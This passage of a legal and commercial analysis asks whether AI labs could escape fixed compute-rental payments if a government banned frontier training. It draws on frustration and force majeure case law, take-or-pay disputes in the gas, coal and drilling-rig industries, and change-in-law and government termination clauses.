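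Serving is below 30% in both figures, so the 40% in the invented example is favorable to the provider. But the figures cover a whole company's spending, and one contract could have a very different mix. They also reflect what labs chose to do when training was legal, which may differ a lot from what labs could do under a ban.

Labs can convert much of their training capacity to serving finished models. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so training clusters need fast, expensive networks. A finished model usually needs far fewer chips to answer queries, so a lab can divide a training cluster into many small groups and run a copy of the model on each. Converting serving capacity to training is harder, because chips scattered over many sites can't easily work together on one large run.

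Switching from training to serving customers has drawbacks. The lab pays for networking it no longer fully uses, its engineers have to adapt the software, and customers may get slightly slower responses from a remote site. The lab also needs enough customers. To show that demand exists, a provider would quote Anthropic's statements to investors about its shared compute and unmet demand.

The example shows how much this matters. The lab pays $10 billion a year and uses 60% of the capacity for training and experiments.

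| What happens during the ban | Capacity in use | Annual fees for idle capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The lab serves customers as before and converts nothing | 40% | $6 billion |
| It converts a third of the training capacity | 60% | $4 billion |
| It converts two thirds of the training capacity | 80% | $2 billion |
| The ban covers only the largest runs, which take 15% of capacity, and the lab converts nothing | 85% | $1.5 billion |

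Even if the lab converts none of its training capacity, a New York court would probably reject its frustration claim. The lab would still be using $4 billion worth of capacity a year for a business that both sides expected it to run. Murphy lost even though the restrictions affected 90% of his sales. If the lab converted a third of its training capacity, its claim would be very weak.

A general ban would free training capacity at every lab, so serving prices might fall and there might be no customers for some of the chips converted to serving. That would make the contract less profitable, which is not enough for frustration. The lab would have to show that the chips had almost no lawful use, and a bad market would be only part of the evidence for that.

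The lab might ask a court to release it from paying for the idle 60% and leave the rest of the contract in place. Section 265 doesn't offer that directly, because it releases a party whose principal purpose has failed and doesn't divide the price by use. The lab would need separate contracts, or one contract with clearly separable parts. If it had signed one order form for a training cluster and another for serving, it could claim the ban had frustrated the purpose of only the first.

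### A cluster bought only for training

In September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI had expanded their agreement by up to $6.5 billion "to power the training of its most advanced next-generation models", bringing the total value of OpenAI's contracts with the company to about $22.4 billion. If the new capacity were only for training, OpenAI could argue that a ban had removed its only reason for buying it.

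The announcement is weaker evidence than that sentence suggests. Its subheading refers to "training and deployment", and CoreWeave's chief executive mentioned inference before training. A press release also doesn't set the terms of use. If the expansion falls under the master agreement, OpenAI may use the servers for its general business unless the order form provides otherwise.

OpenAI could still offer the announcement as evidence of a shared purpose. Clause 13(e) makes the written documents the parties' entire agreement, which generally prevents either side from adding terms from earlier conversations. But in the neon-sign case, Kincaid admitted testimony about what Goodman had told the sales agent to show why the parties made the contract, not to change its terms. The judges in *Krell* used outside evidence in the same way. A New York judge who followed these cases would probably consider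 the announcement but give more weight to clause 2(a).

A lab would have a better claim if Congress later permanently banned the only training run its contract allowed. Suppose the lab rents a cluster for $10 billion a year, solely to train one named model. The provider has built the network to the lab's design for that model and charges extra for it. The contract forbids all other uses and all subletting, and it has no clause about government action.

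That contract resembles the lease that allowed only a saloon, and a court could well end it. But the provider could counter this by waiving the restrictions and letting the lab serve customers on the cluster or sublet it to a drug company. Traynor accepted that argument from Murphy's landlords in *Lloyd*, where their waiver was one of the main reasons the lease still had value. Clause 3(c) of OpenAI's agreement already lets CoreWeave consent to subletting, so CoreWeave could do the same.

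Waiving a restriction to training would help the provider less if the cluster itself were specialized. Some chips and networks suit large training runs much better than other work, and a site might be so large that no other customer could use more than a fraction of it. The lab would then need evidence of what the cluster could do and who wanted it, because the written restriction would be much weaker evidence once the provider had lifted it.

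The lab would have trouble even with a specialized cluster if Congress was already debating a ban when the lab bought it. Vaughan Williams asked in *Krell* whether the parties might have anticipated the event and guarded against it. Lord Justice Romer joined the decision "with some doubt", because he was unsure whether Henry had accepted the risk that the processions would not take place.

### How long the ban must last

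The hypothetical ban lasts twelve months of a five-year contract. American courts have disagreed about interruptions of that length. The wartime lighting order affected Goodman's signs for about fourteen months of a 36-month lease, and the government lifted it before his case ended. Goodman then suggested that the order had only suspended the contract. Kincaid held that the order had ended the contract as soon as it took effect, because nobody could have known then how long it would last.

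The Massachusetts court took the opposite view of the salon's three-month closure. Even if the closure had temporarily frustrated the lease, Shin wrote, it would only have suspended the rent, and the tenant would have owed it afterwards. That follows the Restatement's rule for temporary obstacles, which also applies to impracticability. A lab that won on this basis might still owe $10 billion after a year's delay.

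English courts have dealt with duration in more detail. The leading case is *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr & Co.*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in November 1917. In July 1914, weeks before the First World War began, Dick, Kerr agreed to build a reservoir west of London within six years. The contract allowed extra time for delays, however caused. In February 1916, the Ministry of Munitions ordered the company to stop work and sell much of its equipment for war use.

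The Lords held that the order had ended the contract, rejecting the water board's argument that the contract continued and Dick, Kerr should get more time. Nobody knew how long the stoppage would last, and work that resumed after the war, with new equipment and at postwar prices, would be a different job from the one the contractor had agreed to do. The extension clause was broadly worded, but it covered ordinary building delays, not an interruption that changed the whole contract.

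A provider under a long supply ban could use this case, since it might have to replace its chips and refinance its buildings before resuming. The case helps the lab less, because after a training ban the lab would receive the same servers at the same price, and it would have had access to them throughout.

The lab's best argument under *Dick, Kerr* is that frontier training depends on timing. Suppose a five-year contract starts in 2027 and the ban runs from 2028 to 2031. When training resumes, the lab's chips may be too old to train a frontier model efficiently, so the years after the ban would not give the lab what it had bought. A twelve-month ban would leave much more of the chips' useful life. An English judge would also ask whether the lab could use the chips to serve customers during the ban.

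Under the modern English test, an event frustrates a contract if it makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed to. In *The Sea Angel* (2007), Lord Justice Rix told judges to weigh together the contract's terms and background, what the parties knew and assumed about risk, the kind of event, and how long a reasonable observer would have expected the obstacle to last. A salvage company had hired a ship for up to 20 days to deal with an oil spill near Karachi, and the port authorities then stopped it from leaving for more than three months. The company argued that the delay had frustrated the charter, but it lost, partly because disputes with port authorities were a familiar risk in salvage work.

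*National Carriers v. Panalpina* (1981) is closer to the invented ban. A company leased a warehouse for ten years, and the council closed the only street leading to it for about 20 months. The House of Lords held that the closure did not end the lease, though the tenant could not use the warehouse during that time. The closure lasted for about a sixth of the lease. The invented ban would last for a fifth of the compute contract, but the lab could still use at least 40% of the capacity.

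An open-ended ban would give the lab a stronger case than one with a fixed end date. If Congress banned training until a regulator certified that it was safe, nobody could say whether certification would take six months or ten years. A court that judged the situation as it looked when the ban began might accept that the training purpose was gone. The lab could still use the compute for other things, however, and this would be the main difficulty for its case in both New York and England.

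If the lab won, it would also lose the servers it was using for customers along with the idle ones, because frustration usually ends the contract for both sides. Goodman offered to return his signs, whereas the waxing salon kept its premises and fought eviction, which Shin treated as proof that the lease still had value. A lab that claimed frustration while running its chatbot on the same machines would face the same objection. If it gave up the machines and a court later rejected its claim, it could owe damages for abandoning the contract.

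### What happens to money already paid

Henry never got his £25 deposit back. The trial judge had ruled in his favor, but he dropped that claim on appeal. For the next four decades, when a contract was frustrated, English courts generally did not let customers recover money they had already paid, but excused them from payments that were not yet due.

The House of Lords changed that rule in the *Fibrosa* case of 1942. A Polish company had paid an English manufacturer £1,000 towards textile machines, and Germany then occupied the port where the manufacturer was to deliver them. The buyer recovered its payment because it had received nothing in return. A customer that had received even a small part of what it paid for still could not recover its payment.

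Parliament dealt with that problem in the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943. A party can now recover what it paid before the frustrating event, but the court may let the other side keep some of the money to cover its expenses. In *Gamerco v. ICM* (1995), a promoter had paid $412,500 in advance for a Guns N' Roses concert in Madrid, and the authorities then banned use of the stadium because it was unsafe. The judge ordered the full amount returned, although the band had spent money preparing for the concert.

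American law reaches a similar result through restitution, which makes a party give back a benefit it has no right to keep. Under section 377 of the Restatement, a party excused by frustration may recover for what it has already given the other side. Suppose the lab in the example had prepaid $2 billion, which the provider was to deduct from third-year invoices, and a ban ended the contract at the start of the second year. The lab could claim the $2 billion, less anything it owed for compute already received.

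If the provider has spent the prepayment on chips, an English judge could let it keep part of the money. An American court could also take that spending into account, because the Restatement allows relief "as justice requires" when the ordinary rules would be unfair. The parties can settle the point in the contract, and a clause making the prepayment non-refundable would probably prevail, as one did for the deposit in *Harriscom*.

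The lab's refund depends on winning the frustration claim. Gap argued that the pandemic and the closure orders had ended its lease in March 2020, and it asked for the return of the rent it had paid for late March. The Southern District court found that the lease had not ended that month and dismissed the refund claim along with Gap's other claims. A lab that lost would get nothing back during the ban, and the provider could apply the $2 billion prepayment to later invoices as the contract required. If a court found only a temporary frustration, the provider would normally keep the prepayment until service and payment resumed.

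## Have earlier government orders released buyers from take-or-pay contracts?

Gas buyers, coal buyers and oil companies renting drilling rigs have all tried to escape minimum payments after a government order. In the case closest to a training ban, the buyer won, but only because its contract reduced the minimum payment when the buyer could not use the gas. OpenAI's master agreement with CoreWeave has no such term.

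### The fertilizer maker that won

International Minerals and Chemical Corporation (IMC) ran a potash mine and processing plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It bought its gas from a pipeline company, Llano, under a 1972 contract that required it to pay for a minimum quantity each year even if it took less.

About 60% of the gas went to nine evaporators that boiled water off dissolved ore to make fertilizer. The evaporators also released fine dust, and in December 1978 New Mexico's environmental board limited their emissions. IMC considered two kinds of filter and a different evaporator, but all three had technical problems, and about a year of experiments with solar evaporation also failed. A chemical process then worked, so IMC shut down the evaporators and took less than its minimum amount of gas for the last eighteen months of the contract. The trial court ordered IMC to pay $3.4 million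 for the gas it had not taken, even though Llano had resold that gas at a higher price.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment. Judge Barrett (1985), in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano, Incorporated*, first rejected IMC's claim under the force majeure clause. IMC had given inadequate notice because it told Llano that it would use less gas but did not explain why. He also held that a take-or-pay buyer can perform either by taking the gas and paying for it or by paying without taking it. IMC could therefore still have paid, even if the emissions rule stopped it from taking the gas.

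IMC was excused under a separate clause, which required the minimum purchase to be adjusted if the buyer was "unable to receive gas" for a reason beyond the parties' reasonable control. Barrett read "unable" to mean that taking the gas had become impracticable, because the clause would never apply if read literally. IMC could always have taken the gas and vented it into the air. IMC had no technically suitable way to meet the rule and keep the evaporators running, so it owed nothing for the gas it had not taken.

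Llano also complained that IMC had switched processes well before the final deadline of December 1984. The court replied that the law should encourage companies to cooperate with regulators, not to stall. IMC had also helped write the rule and get a more flexible timetable into it, but the court did not regard this as improper collusion. A lab that had testified in favor of a training ban could cite that part of the decision if its provider accused it of creating its own excuse.

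The lab in the invented example uses 60% of its capacity for training, the same share as IMC's evaporators. If its contract had IMC's adjustment clause, the lab could argue that a training ban reduced its bill from $10 billion to $4 billion. IMC had no other use for the gas at its plant, but a lab can move many of its training chips to serving customers. If it could convert a third of those used for training, it would be "unable" to use only 40% of its total capacity, and its bill would fall only to $6 billion.

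If the contract has no adjustment clause, the provider could cite the court's reasoning that a buyer unable to take the product can still pay for it.

### The electric utility that lost

In 1978, Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal, which had a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton and had risen to $44 by 1985. The state commission that regulated NIPSCO's rates then ordered it to buy electricity from other utilities wherever that was cheaper than generating its own. NIPSCO could no longer expect to recover the cost of the coal from its customers. It stopped taking deliveries and asked a court to excuse it.

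NIPSCO had a broad force majeure clause that let it stop taking coal if a government order "wholly or partly" prevented it from using the coal. A jury still awarded Carbon County $181 million, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the award in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986). Judge Posner held that the commission's orders had not prevented NIPSCO from using the coal, because it could still burn it at a loss. NIPSCO had agreed to a minimum price and a fixed quantity, so it had accepted the risk that other energy would become cheaper.

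The court rejected NIPSCO's claims of impracticability and frustration for the same reason. A fixed-price contract also allocates the risk of price changes that governments cause, so it did not matter that a government agency had contributed to the loss. But the judge said that an order shutting one of NIPSCO's plants for safety or environmental reasons would have been "a true case of force majeure."

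| | *Llano* | *Carbon County* |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's promise | Take a minimum quantity of gas or pay for the shortfall | Take a fixed quantity of coal at or above a minimum price |
| Most helpful clause | Minimum adjusts if the buyer is unable to receive gas | Buyer may stop deliveries if an order wholly or partly prevents it from using the coal |
| Government order | Emissions limit that the buyer's evaporators could not meet | Orders to buy cheaper electricity, which kept the buyer from passing on its coal costs |
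| Court's reasoning | The buyer had no practicable way to keep using the gas | The buyer could still use the coal, but at a loss |
| Result | Buyer owed nothing for the gas it did not take | Buyer owed $181 million |

The two results are consistent. New Mexico's rule stopped IMC from running the equipment that used the gas, whereas Indiana's orders only made NIPSCO's coal a bad bargain. A training ban is more like New Mexico's rule because it forbids an activity that uses the product. A lab with NIPSCO's clause, which covers an order that *partly* prevents use, would have a good claim to stop paying for training capacity it could not use in any other way. Although NIPSCO lost, its clause is better suited to a training ban than OpenAI's.

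Other AI laws would be more like *Carbon County*. Under Amodei's proposal, a regulator could let a lab train a model but prohibit its release. The lab could still use every server for training, although it might earn nothing from the result. Similarly, a tax on training compute would raise the lab's costs but wouldn't prevent it from using the servers.

Neither decision binds a New York court, because the Tenth Circuit applied New Mexico law and the Seventh Circuit applied Indiana law. New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly, so even a clause like NIPSCO's could be less useful to a lab there.

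A lab that broke its contract might also owe a larger share of the price than NIPSCO did. NIPSCO would have owed an estimated $1 billion over the life of its contract, but the damages were $181 million because they deducted the mining costs that the mine's owners avoided when it closed. A compute provider saves much less when a customer leaves, because it has already bought the chips and still owes rent and debt service. The provider in the example has fixed costs of $6.5 billion a year, so it would lose at least that much for each year of lost fees until it found another customer.

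### Drilling rigs after the Deepwater Horizon disaster

Oil companies hire offshore rigs much as AI labs rent servers, by committing to a daily rate for months or years. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the US government stopped most deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 27, the Interior secretary recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs (reproduced in a presentation by the law firm Jones Walker, 2010).

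Within days of the drilling halt, the oil company Anadarko was claiming force majeure for three of its four rigs in the Gulf, according to Rigzone's *Tapering Utilization in Gulf of Mexico Likely*. One was the *Noble Amos Runner*. On June 4, its owner, Noble Corporation, told investors that it expected Anadarko to try to terminate the contract. Later that month, Anadarko asked a federal court to cancel the contract, according to *Anadarko Says Drill Freeze Should End Rig Contract* (Vanderford, 2010). Noble disputed the termination. Anadarko's claim is evidence of how quickly a customer may try to leave a contract after a halt, but it doesn't establish that the customer was entitled to leave.

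Other customers negotiated. According to NS Energy, Noble and the customer for its *Clyde Boudreaux* rig agreed on a standby period. They also agreed to negotiate a new contract at $397,500 a day for the time left on the old one, not counting the standby period. The halt would therefore postpone the remaining rental period without using it up. A lab and its provider could do the same with a year of compute, although the chips would be a year older when the lab used them.

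Rigzone reported that the oil company Cobalt would use the force majeure clause in its contract for one rig, at a cost of $15 million. With the owner's help, Cobalt sublet a second rig, the new *Ensco 8503*, to a company drilling outside the Gulf, and told shareholders that this removed its exposure to standby costs.

Subletting worked because the moratorium applied to one area and the rig could be moved elsewhere. A data center can't move, but its servers can do other work for customers almost anywhere, and a training ban would leave that work legal. The lab would still need permission to sublet, and OpenAI can't sublet unless CoreWeave agrees. Cobalt also needed only one operator to take one rig, whereas after a general training ban every lab might be looking for customers at the same time.

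A customer may also end a contract for a reason unrelated to the government's order. Marathon had agreed to hire the rig *Noble Jim Day* for four years at $515,000 a day, or about $750 million. It ended the contract while deepwater work was still stopped. Marathon said it did so because it had not accepted the rig by December 31, 2010, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Marathon ends contract for Noble's Jim Day semi*. Noble replied that the rig was ready and that Marathon should have accepted it.

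Compute contracts create the same opportunity. OpenAI can end its agreement with Cerebras over late delivery, and Microsoft has a similar right against Nebius. Customers short of compute might normally overlook a delay of a few weeks, but a training ban would give them a strong financial reason to enforce the deadline. They would not need to prove that the ban excused their purchase obligations.

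Noble Corporation later told investors that it had reconsidered how its contracts dealt with US political risk and force majeure claims. Compute providers could do the same after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so a lab that signs its next contract after such a scare may get worse terms than it has now.

### The rig that Tullow could have used elsewhere

A court did rule on a dispute over a later moratorium. Tullow Ghana, an oil company, had hired the *West Leo* rig from Seadrill until June 2018 for about $600,000 a day. It planned to use the rig at the TEN oilfields and then, from October 2016, at the Greater Jubilee field. Ivory Coast claimed the waters around TEN, and in April 2015 an international tribunal ordered Ghana to prevent new drilling there until the tribunal had decided the boundary. Ghana sent Tullow the order and invited the company to comply.

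The order barely affected Tullow's plans for the rig. Tullow could still finish wells it had already started at TEN, and Greater Jubilee was outside the disputed area. But in February 2016 Tullow discovered serious damage to the vessel that processed oil at Jubilee, and Ghana then held back approval for the Greater Jubilee project. By October, the rig had no planned work. The market rate for such rigs was also falling, and was only $150,000 to $200,000 a day by the end of the year. Tullow terminated the contract in December, relying on a force majeure clause that listed a "drilling moratorium imposed by the government".

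A government moratorium on new drilling did not excuse Tullow from its contract with Seadrill, which sued for $277.4 million and won in the English High Court. In *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited*, Mr Justice Teare (2018) accepted that Ghana had imposed a moratorium, even though its letter only invited Tullow to comply. But the contract excused a party only "if and to the extent that" a listed force majeure event prevented it from performing. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of the judgment, *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018), this meant the event had to be the sole effective cause. The moratorium had stopped new drilling at TEN, but a lack of government approval, which was not a listed event, had stopped drilling at Greater Jubilee.

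A training ban could easily take effect while a lab was already delaying its next run for safety reasons or waiting for a late shipment of chips. If the lab's contract had Tullow's wording, the provider could argue that the ban was only one of two causes. The lab would have a stronger case if its records showed that it had been ready to start training on the day the ban took effect.

One Tullow manager had asked in an email whether "with a bit of manipulation" the company could use the tribunal's order to claim force majeure. One witness also connected an internal "Project Voldemort" with ending the rig contract. The judge was not surprised that Tullow had looked for a way out of the contract after rig prices collapsed. Tullow's motive did not decide the case, but where its witnesses contradicted its documents, he generally preferred the documents.

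Tullow would have lost even if the moratorium had been the only cause, because the contract required it to make reasonable efforts to avoid the effects of force majeure and it could have used the rig for other work. Two wells at Jubilee needed repairs, which Tullow's lawyer estimated would cost $50 million to $60 million each. Tullow's witnesses argued that the wells were safe and that there was no business case for repairing them yet. Teare held that Tullow also had to consider Seadrill's interest in having work for the rig. Extra cost or lower profit did not excuse Tullow, although it would not have had to do something pointless, such as completing a well it knew was dry.

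A lab with a similar clause would probably have to use its training chips to serve customers, even if that earned less than it had hoped to make from a new model. It would not have to run calculations that nobody wanted just to keep the chips busy. OpenAI's agreement supports the same conclusion, because an event counts as force majeure only if the party could not reasonably circumvent it.

The case also weakens OpenAI's argument that being unable to train is a "failure" that would let it terminate after 30 days. Tullow's contract let it terminate after 60 days of force majeure, and Tullow at first argued that the moratorium only had to last that long. The judge held that the moratorium also had to prevent a party from fulfilling a term of the contract for those 60 days. He accepted that Tullow could leave the rig idle without breaking its contract. He assumed in Tullow's favor that failing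 to provide a drilling plan could count, but only so that he could decide causation. A lab that is free to leave its servers idle would have the same difficulty showing that a pause prevented it from fulfilling a term of its contract.

The contract let Tullow terminate for its own convenience by paying 60% of the daily rate for the rest of the term, and the court used that rate for most of what Tullow owed. CMS Law-Now (2018) put the total at about $254 million. The Irish Times' *Tullow Oil to pay $140m following row over contract for rig* (2018) reported that Tullow itself would pay $140 million, with other parties also liable. A lab whose contract has no such right would have to negotiate one or risk a claim for much more.

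### How the gas industry settled its take-or-pay debts

In the 1980s, federal regulators put almost the whole American gas pipeline industry in a position like NIPSCO's. The main source for this account is the US Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989).

At the time, pipeline companies bought gas from producers and resold it, mostly to local gas companies. Between 1977 and 1982, when prices were high, many pipeline companies signed take-or-pay contracts with producers. Demand then fell because of a recession, warm winters and cheaper oil. By the end of 1983, the pipeline companies faced more than $5 billion in claims for gas they had not taken.

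Until then, the pipelines had some protection because their own customers owed them minimum payments too. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulated the pipelines, removed that protection in stages:

- **Order 380** took the cost of gas out of the customers' minimum bills. A local gas company no longer had to pay a pipeline for gas it did not take, but the pipeline still owed its producers.
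- **Order 436**, issued in 1985, set up a program to open the pipelines to other sellers' gas. Customers of a participating pipeline could buy cheaper gas directly from producers and pay the pipeline only to carry it.
- **Order 500** followed after a federal appeals court held that the commission had not properly considered how Order 436 would affect the pipelines' take-or-pay debts. It set up a system for sharing the cost among producers, pipelines and customers.

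None of these orders canceled the producers' contracts. A federal appeals court rejected one buyer's argument that a lack of demand for gas was force majeure. Order 500 did give the pipelines bargaining power. With some exceptions, a pipeline could refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer agreed to count that gas toward the pipeline's take-or-pay debt. A producer that wanted to reach new customers therefore had a reason to settle.

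By the end of 1989, pipelines had eliminated $16 billion of existing liability and $28 billion of future liability by paying producers about $8.6 billion in settlements. The US Department of Justice puts the average at 18.6 cents per dollar of liability, though its rounded totals come closer to 20 cents. The pipelines absorbed $3.4 billion, charged the same amount directly to their customers, and recovered the remaining $1.8 billion or so through surcharges on the gas they sold or carried.

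Customers that had bought less gas from a pipeline had to pay more of the direct charge, because the commission considered them more responsible for the pipeline's debts. In December 1989, a federal appeals court held that the commission, despite its broad power over prices, could not lawfully divide the cost this way, because doing so based new charges on past purchases. The government asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision.

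A lab is in much the same position as a pipeline was after Order 380. The lab owes its compute provider a fixed minimum for years, but many of its own customers can leave at short notice. A law that drove those customers away would reduce the lab's income but not its compute bill.

However, labs should not expect to settle for 20 cents on the dollar. A producer that gave up a take-or-pay claim usually still had the gas and could sell it later, so it lost much less than the face value of the claim. A compute provider cannot sell unused hours later. If the provider in the example accepted 18.6% of the $6 billion the lab owed for idle capacity, it would receive about $1.1 billion, plus $4 billion for the capacity still in use. It would still be $1.4 billion short of its fixed debt service and rent, before paying for electricity or staff. It would have to find other customers for the idle machines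 or get its own lenders to accept less.

The pipelines also had help from the commission, which controlled access to them and so could require producers to cooperate in exchange for access to new customers. No regulator has comparable power over compute providers. A training ban that did not deal with existing contracts would leave each lab to bargain alone with its providers, who could rely on the lab's signed promise to pay.

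### Nvidia's unsold H20 chips

The AI industry has already had a smaller version of this problem. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US controls on exports to China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the chip there. Nvidia had already built up stock and committed to buying more from its suppliers. In May, it reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

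The order restricted what Nvidia could do with the chips, but it did not forbid Nvidia's suppliers to make them or Nvidia to pay for them. Nvidia recorded the loss as its own. This accounting charge is weaker evidence than a court decision, because it records what Nvidia expected to lose, and Nvidia may have had good commercial reasons not to fight its suppliers. Still, the charge is consistent with *Carbon County*, since the order closed the market Nvidia sold into but left its suppliers free to deliver.

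Nvidia had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but reusing some of the materials reduced it. It later sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. A lab could also reduce its loss by finding another use for the compute it had bought, but it would have to act faster. Nvidia could store unsold chips while it looked for a buyer, whereas a lab paying $10 billion a year for compute loses about $16 million for each day that the share it uses for training sits idle.

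## What do change-in-law and regulatory-termination clauses add?

The fertilizer maker IMC won because its contract reduced the minimum purchase when it could not take the gas. A party can adjust a contract more easily under a change-in-law clause, because it need not show that the new law prevented it from performing. It normally has to show only that the law changed after a set date, that the clause covers the change, and that the change raised its costs or delayed it. The remedy may be a new price, postponed obligations or compensation.

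That would remove a lab's main difficulty with force majeure, which is that a training ban does not stop it from paying.

The Supreme Court of India applied force majeure and change-in-law clauses to the same contracts in *Energy Watchdog v. Central Electricity Regulatory Commission* (2017). Power companies had promised to sell electricity for 25 years, and some had based their prices on cheap Indonesian coal. Indonesia then required its exporters to charge market prices. The court rejected the companies' force majeure claim because they could still generate electricity, though at greater cost, and because the clause excluded changes in fuel prices.

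The companies also claimed a change in law. This claim failed for the Indonesian rule because the court read "law" in the contracts to mean Indian law. But India had also changed its own coal distribution policy, leaving some generators with less domestic coal than they had been promised. The court held that this was a change in law, so the contracts entitled those generators to payments that restored their economic position.

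A lab with servers in several countries would also need to check how the clause defines "law". Under the Restatement, a foreign government's order can support a claim of impracticability, but a change-in-law clause covers only the laws included in its definition.

### How the clause works, step by step

Suppose the lab in the invented example has a change-in-law clause, and Congress bans training for the second year of its five-year contract. A typical clause would work like this:

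1. The contract sets a baseline date, often the day of signing. The lab bears the cost of laws already in force on that date, and many clauses also exclude bills that a legislature had published by then.
2. The contract defines "law". A definition limited to statutes and regulations would cover the ban but might not cover a letter to one company, such as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026.
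3. The lab shows that the ban is a qualifying change, meaning one for which the contract provides relief. Many clauses exclude tax increases or changes below a minimum cost.
4. The lab gives notice by the contract's deadline, describing the ban, its likely effects and the relief the lab wants.
5. The parties adjust the contract using whatever formula it contains, and the lab has to show that it tried to reduce its loss.
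6. If they can't agree, an expert, arbitrator or court decides the adjustment. Some clauses instead let one or both parties terminate after a fixed period.

The formula for adjusting payments can matter more than whether the ban qualifies. If the clause must leave the provider no worse off, the lab saves only what the provider saves. If the provider switched off the idle machines and spent $800 million less on electricity, the lab's bill would fall from $10 billion to $9.2 billion, even though the lab had proved everything the clause required. A clause that restored the lab's position instead could cut the bill much further, but the provider would then bear the loss.

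Quinn Emanuel recommends that companies worried about export controls or changes in law address them expressly in the contract. The firm says that in many contracts it is better to supplement the force majeure clause with a tailored change-in-law or price-adjustment clause. It also recommends stating whether an event must be unforeseeable and, if so, from what date. For a lab, that would limit arguments about whether open letters it had read before signing made a pause foreseeable.

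### Where a training ban would fall under the UK model

British public bodies used a detailed version of this clause in contracts with private companies that financed, built and maintained schools, hospitals and other public buildings. HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (December 2012 draft) covers force majeure in section 15.4 and change in law in a separate chapter. Clause 16.2 defines a change in law, clauses 16.5.1 and 16.5.2 cover the different categories, and clause 16.6.8 sets out what happens after a qualifying change. The government stopped using PF2 for new projects in 2018, but existing contracts continued.

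The model separates three kinds of change:

- A discriminatory change expressly applies to this project, this contractor or contractors on such government projects, and not to others.
- A specific change refers to the kind of work or service the contractor provides, such as a new rule for companies that run prisons.
- A general change is any other change in law, such as a higher minimum wage.

The public authority compensates the contractor for discriminatory and specific changes in law. The contractor bears most of the running costs from general changes, although under PF2 the authority paid for building work that an unforeseeable general change required.

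A frontier-training ban fits the middle category best, since it targets one activity but applies to every company that does it. But that classification depends on whose business the clause describes. The UK wording describes the *contractor's* service, and in a compute contract the provider fills the contractor's role. A law that forbids developers to train models does not refer to renting out servers, so if a lab copied the UK definitions unchanged, the ban might count only as a general change.

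| Order | If the clause describes the provider's business | If the clause describes the lab's business |
|---|---|---|
| No developer may run large training runs | Probably general | Specific |
| No provider may supply compute for large training runs | Specific | Probably specific |
| One named lab must stop training | Probably general | Discriminatory |
| All large electricity users pay a new tax | General | General |

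The UK allocation of cost is also hard to apply to a compute contract. A public authority belongs to the same state that makes the law, so it seems fair for the authority to pay when that state singles out its contractor. Neither a lab nor a cloud company makes the law, so a lab can't simply cite the UK model to argue that the provider should pay for specific changes in law. It would have to persuade the provider to take on the risk, probably for a higher price.

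The baseline date could exclude a ban that was already under discussion. The UK definition leaves out legislation published as a bill before signing. Under that wording, California's November 2026 recommendations for emergency shutdown powers would not by themselves prevent relief under a later statute, because they were not yet a bill. But if a legislator introduced a bill containing those powers in January and the lab signed in February, the clause might give the lab no relief when the bill passed.

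Chapter 23 of the model does not list a change in law as a ground for early termination. If the law changed and a public authority no longer wanted a building, it would have to terminate voluntarily under section 23.5 and pay compensation. Public bodies could vary some of this wording, since HM Treasury's user guide labels some drafting "required" and some only "suitable" or "recommended".

### Who pays when a power plant has to stop

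Under power-purchase agreements, the long contracts through which utilities and large companies buy electricity, the buyer often pays for a plant even when it is idle. Many agreements with gas or coal plants split the price into a capacity charge, which covers the cost of building the plant and keeping it ready, and an energy charge, which covers fuel and is due only when the plant runs. At an illustrative $10 per kilowatt per month, a 500-megawatt plant would earn $60 million a year in capacity charges even if the buyer never ordered any electricity.

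Wind and solar plants have no fuel cost to save, so their contracts commonly require the buyer to pay for power it turns away as if the plant had delivered it. In many US contracts, the buyer pays when it cuts the plant's output for its own commercial reasons but not when the grid operator does so in an emergency. Some agreements with state-owned utilities require the utility to keep paying capacity charges even when its own government stops the plant.

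A lab should be careful about copying that two-part price. If a government ordered the provider to switch off its machines, the lab would still owe the capacity charge, perhaps the $6.5 billion a year the example provider needs for debt service and rent. Under OpenAI's terms with CoreWeave, the lab would owe nothing. The two-part price would help a lab more under a training ban, because the lab could stop paying for electricity it wasn't using.

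### What the US government pays when it stops a contract

In US government contracts, the standard stop-work clause (Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.242-15) lets a contracting officer order a contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. The contractor must keep its costs down during the stoppage, and the officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work. If work resumes, the contractor can get a higher price or a later deadline for the extra cost or time, but it must claim this within 30 days after the stoppage ends.

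The government can also terminate for convenience, even if the contractor has not breached the contract. Under the usual fixed-price clause, 52.249-2, the government pays for completed work, the costs of unfinished work, a reasonable profit on the work done, and the cost of settling with subcontractors. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract. The contractor normally has a year to submit its settlement proposal.

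The government normally buys cloud computing as a commercial service, so paragraph (l) of clause 52.212-4 applies instead of 52.249-2. Under that paragraph, the government pays the share of the price that matches the work already done, plus reasonable charges that resulted from the termination. The federal cost rules that govern 52.249-2 do not apply. Those rules do not allow interest on borrowing, so a highly indebted cloud company could do badly under them.

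These are the long-established clause numbers. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the text in a recent contract may differ.

If the lab in the example had negotiated a clause like the commercial one and ended its contract after the first year, it would no longer owe the $40 billion for the remaining four years. The provider would still claim its termination charges and would argue that they included debt service and rent on machines it had bought for the lab. Those could reach $26 billion over four years, before subtracting what the provider earned from new customers. A convenience clause can therefore lead to a large dispute unless it states a fee or a formula.

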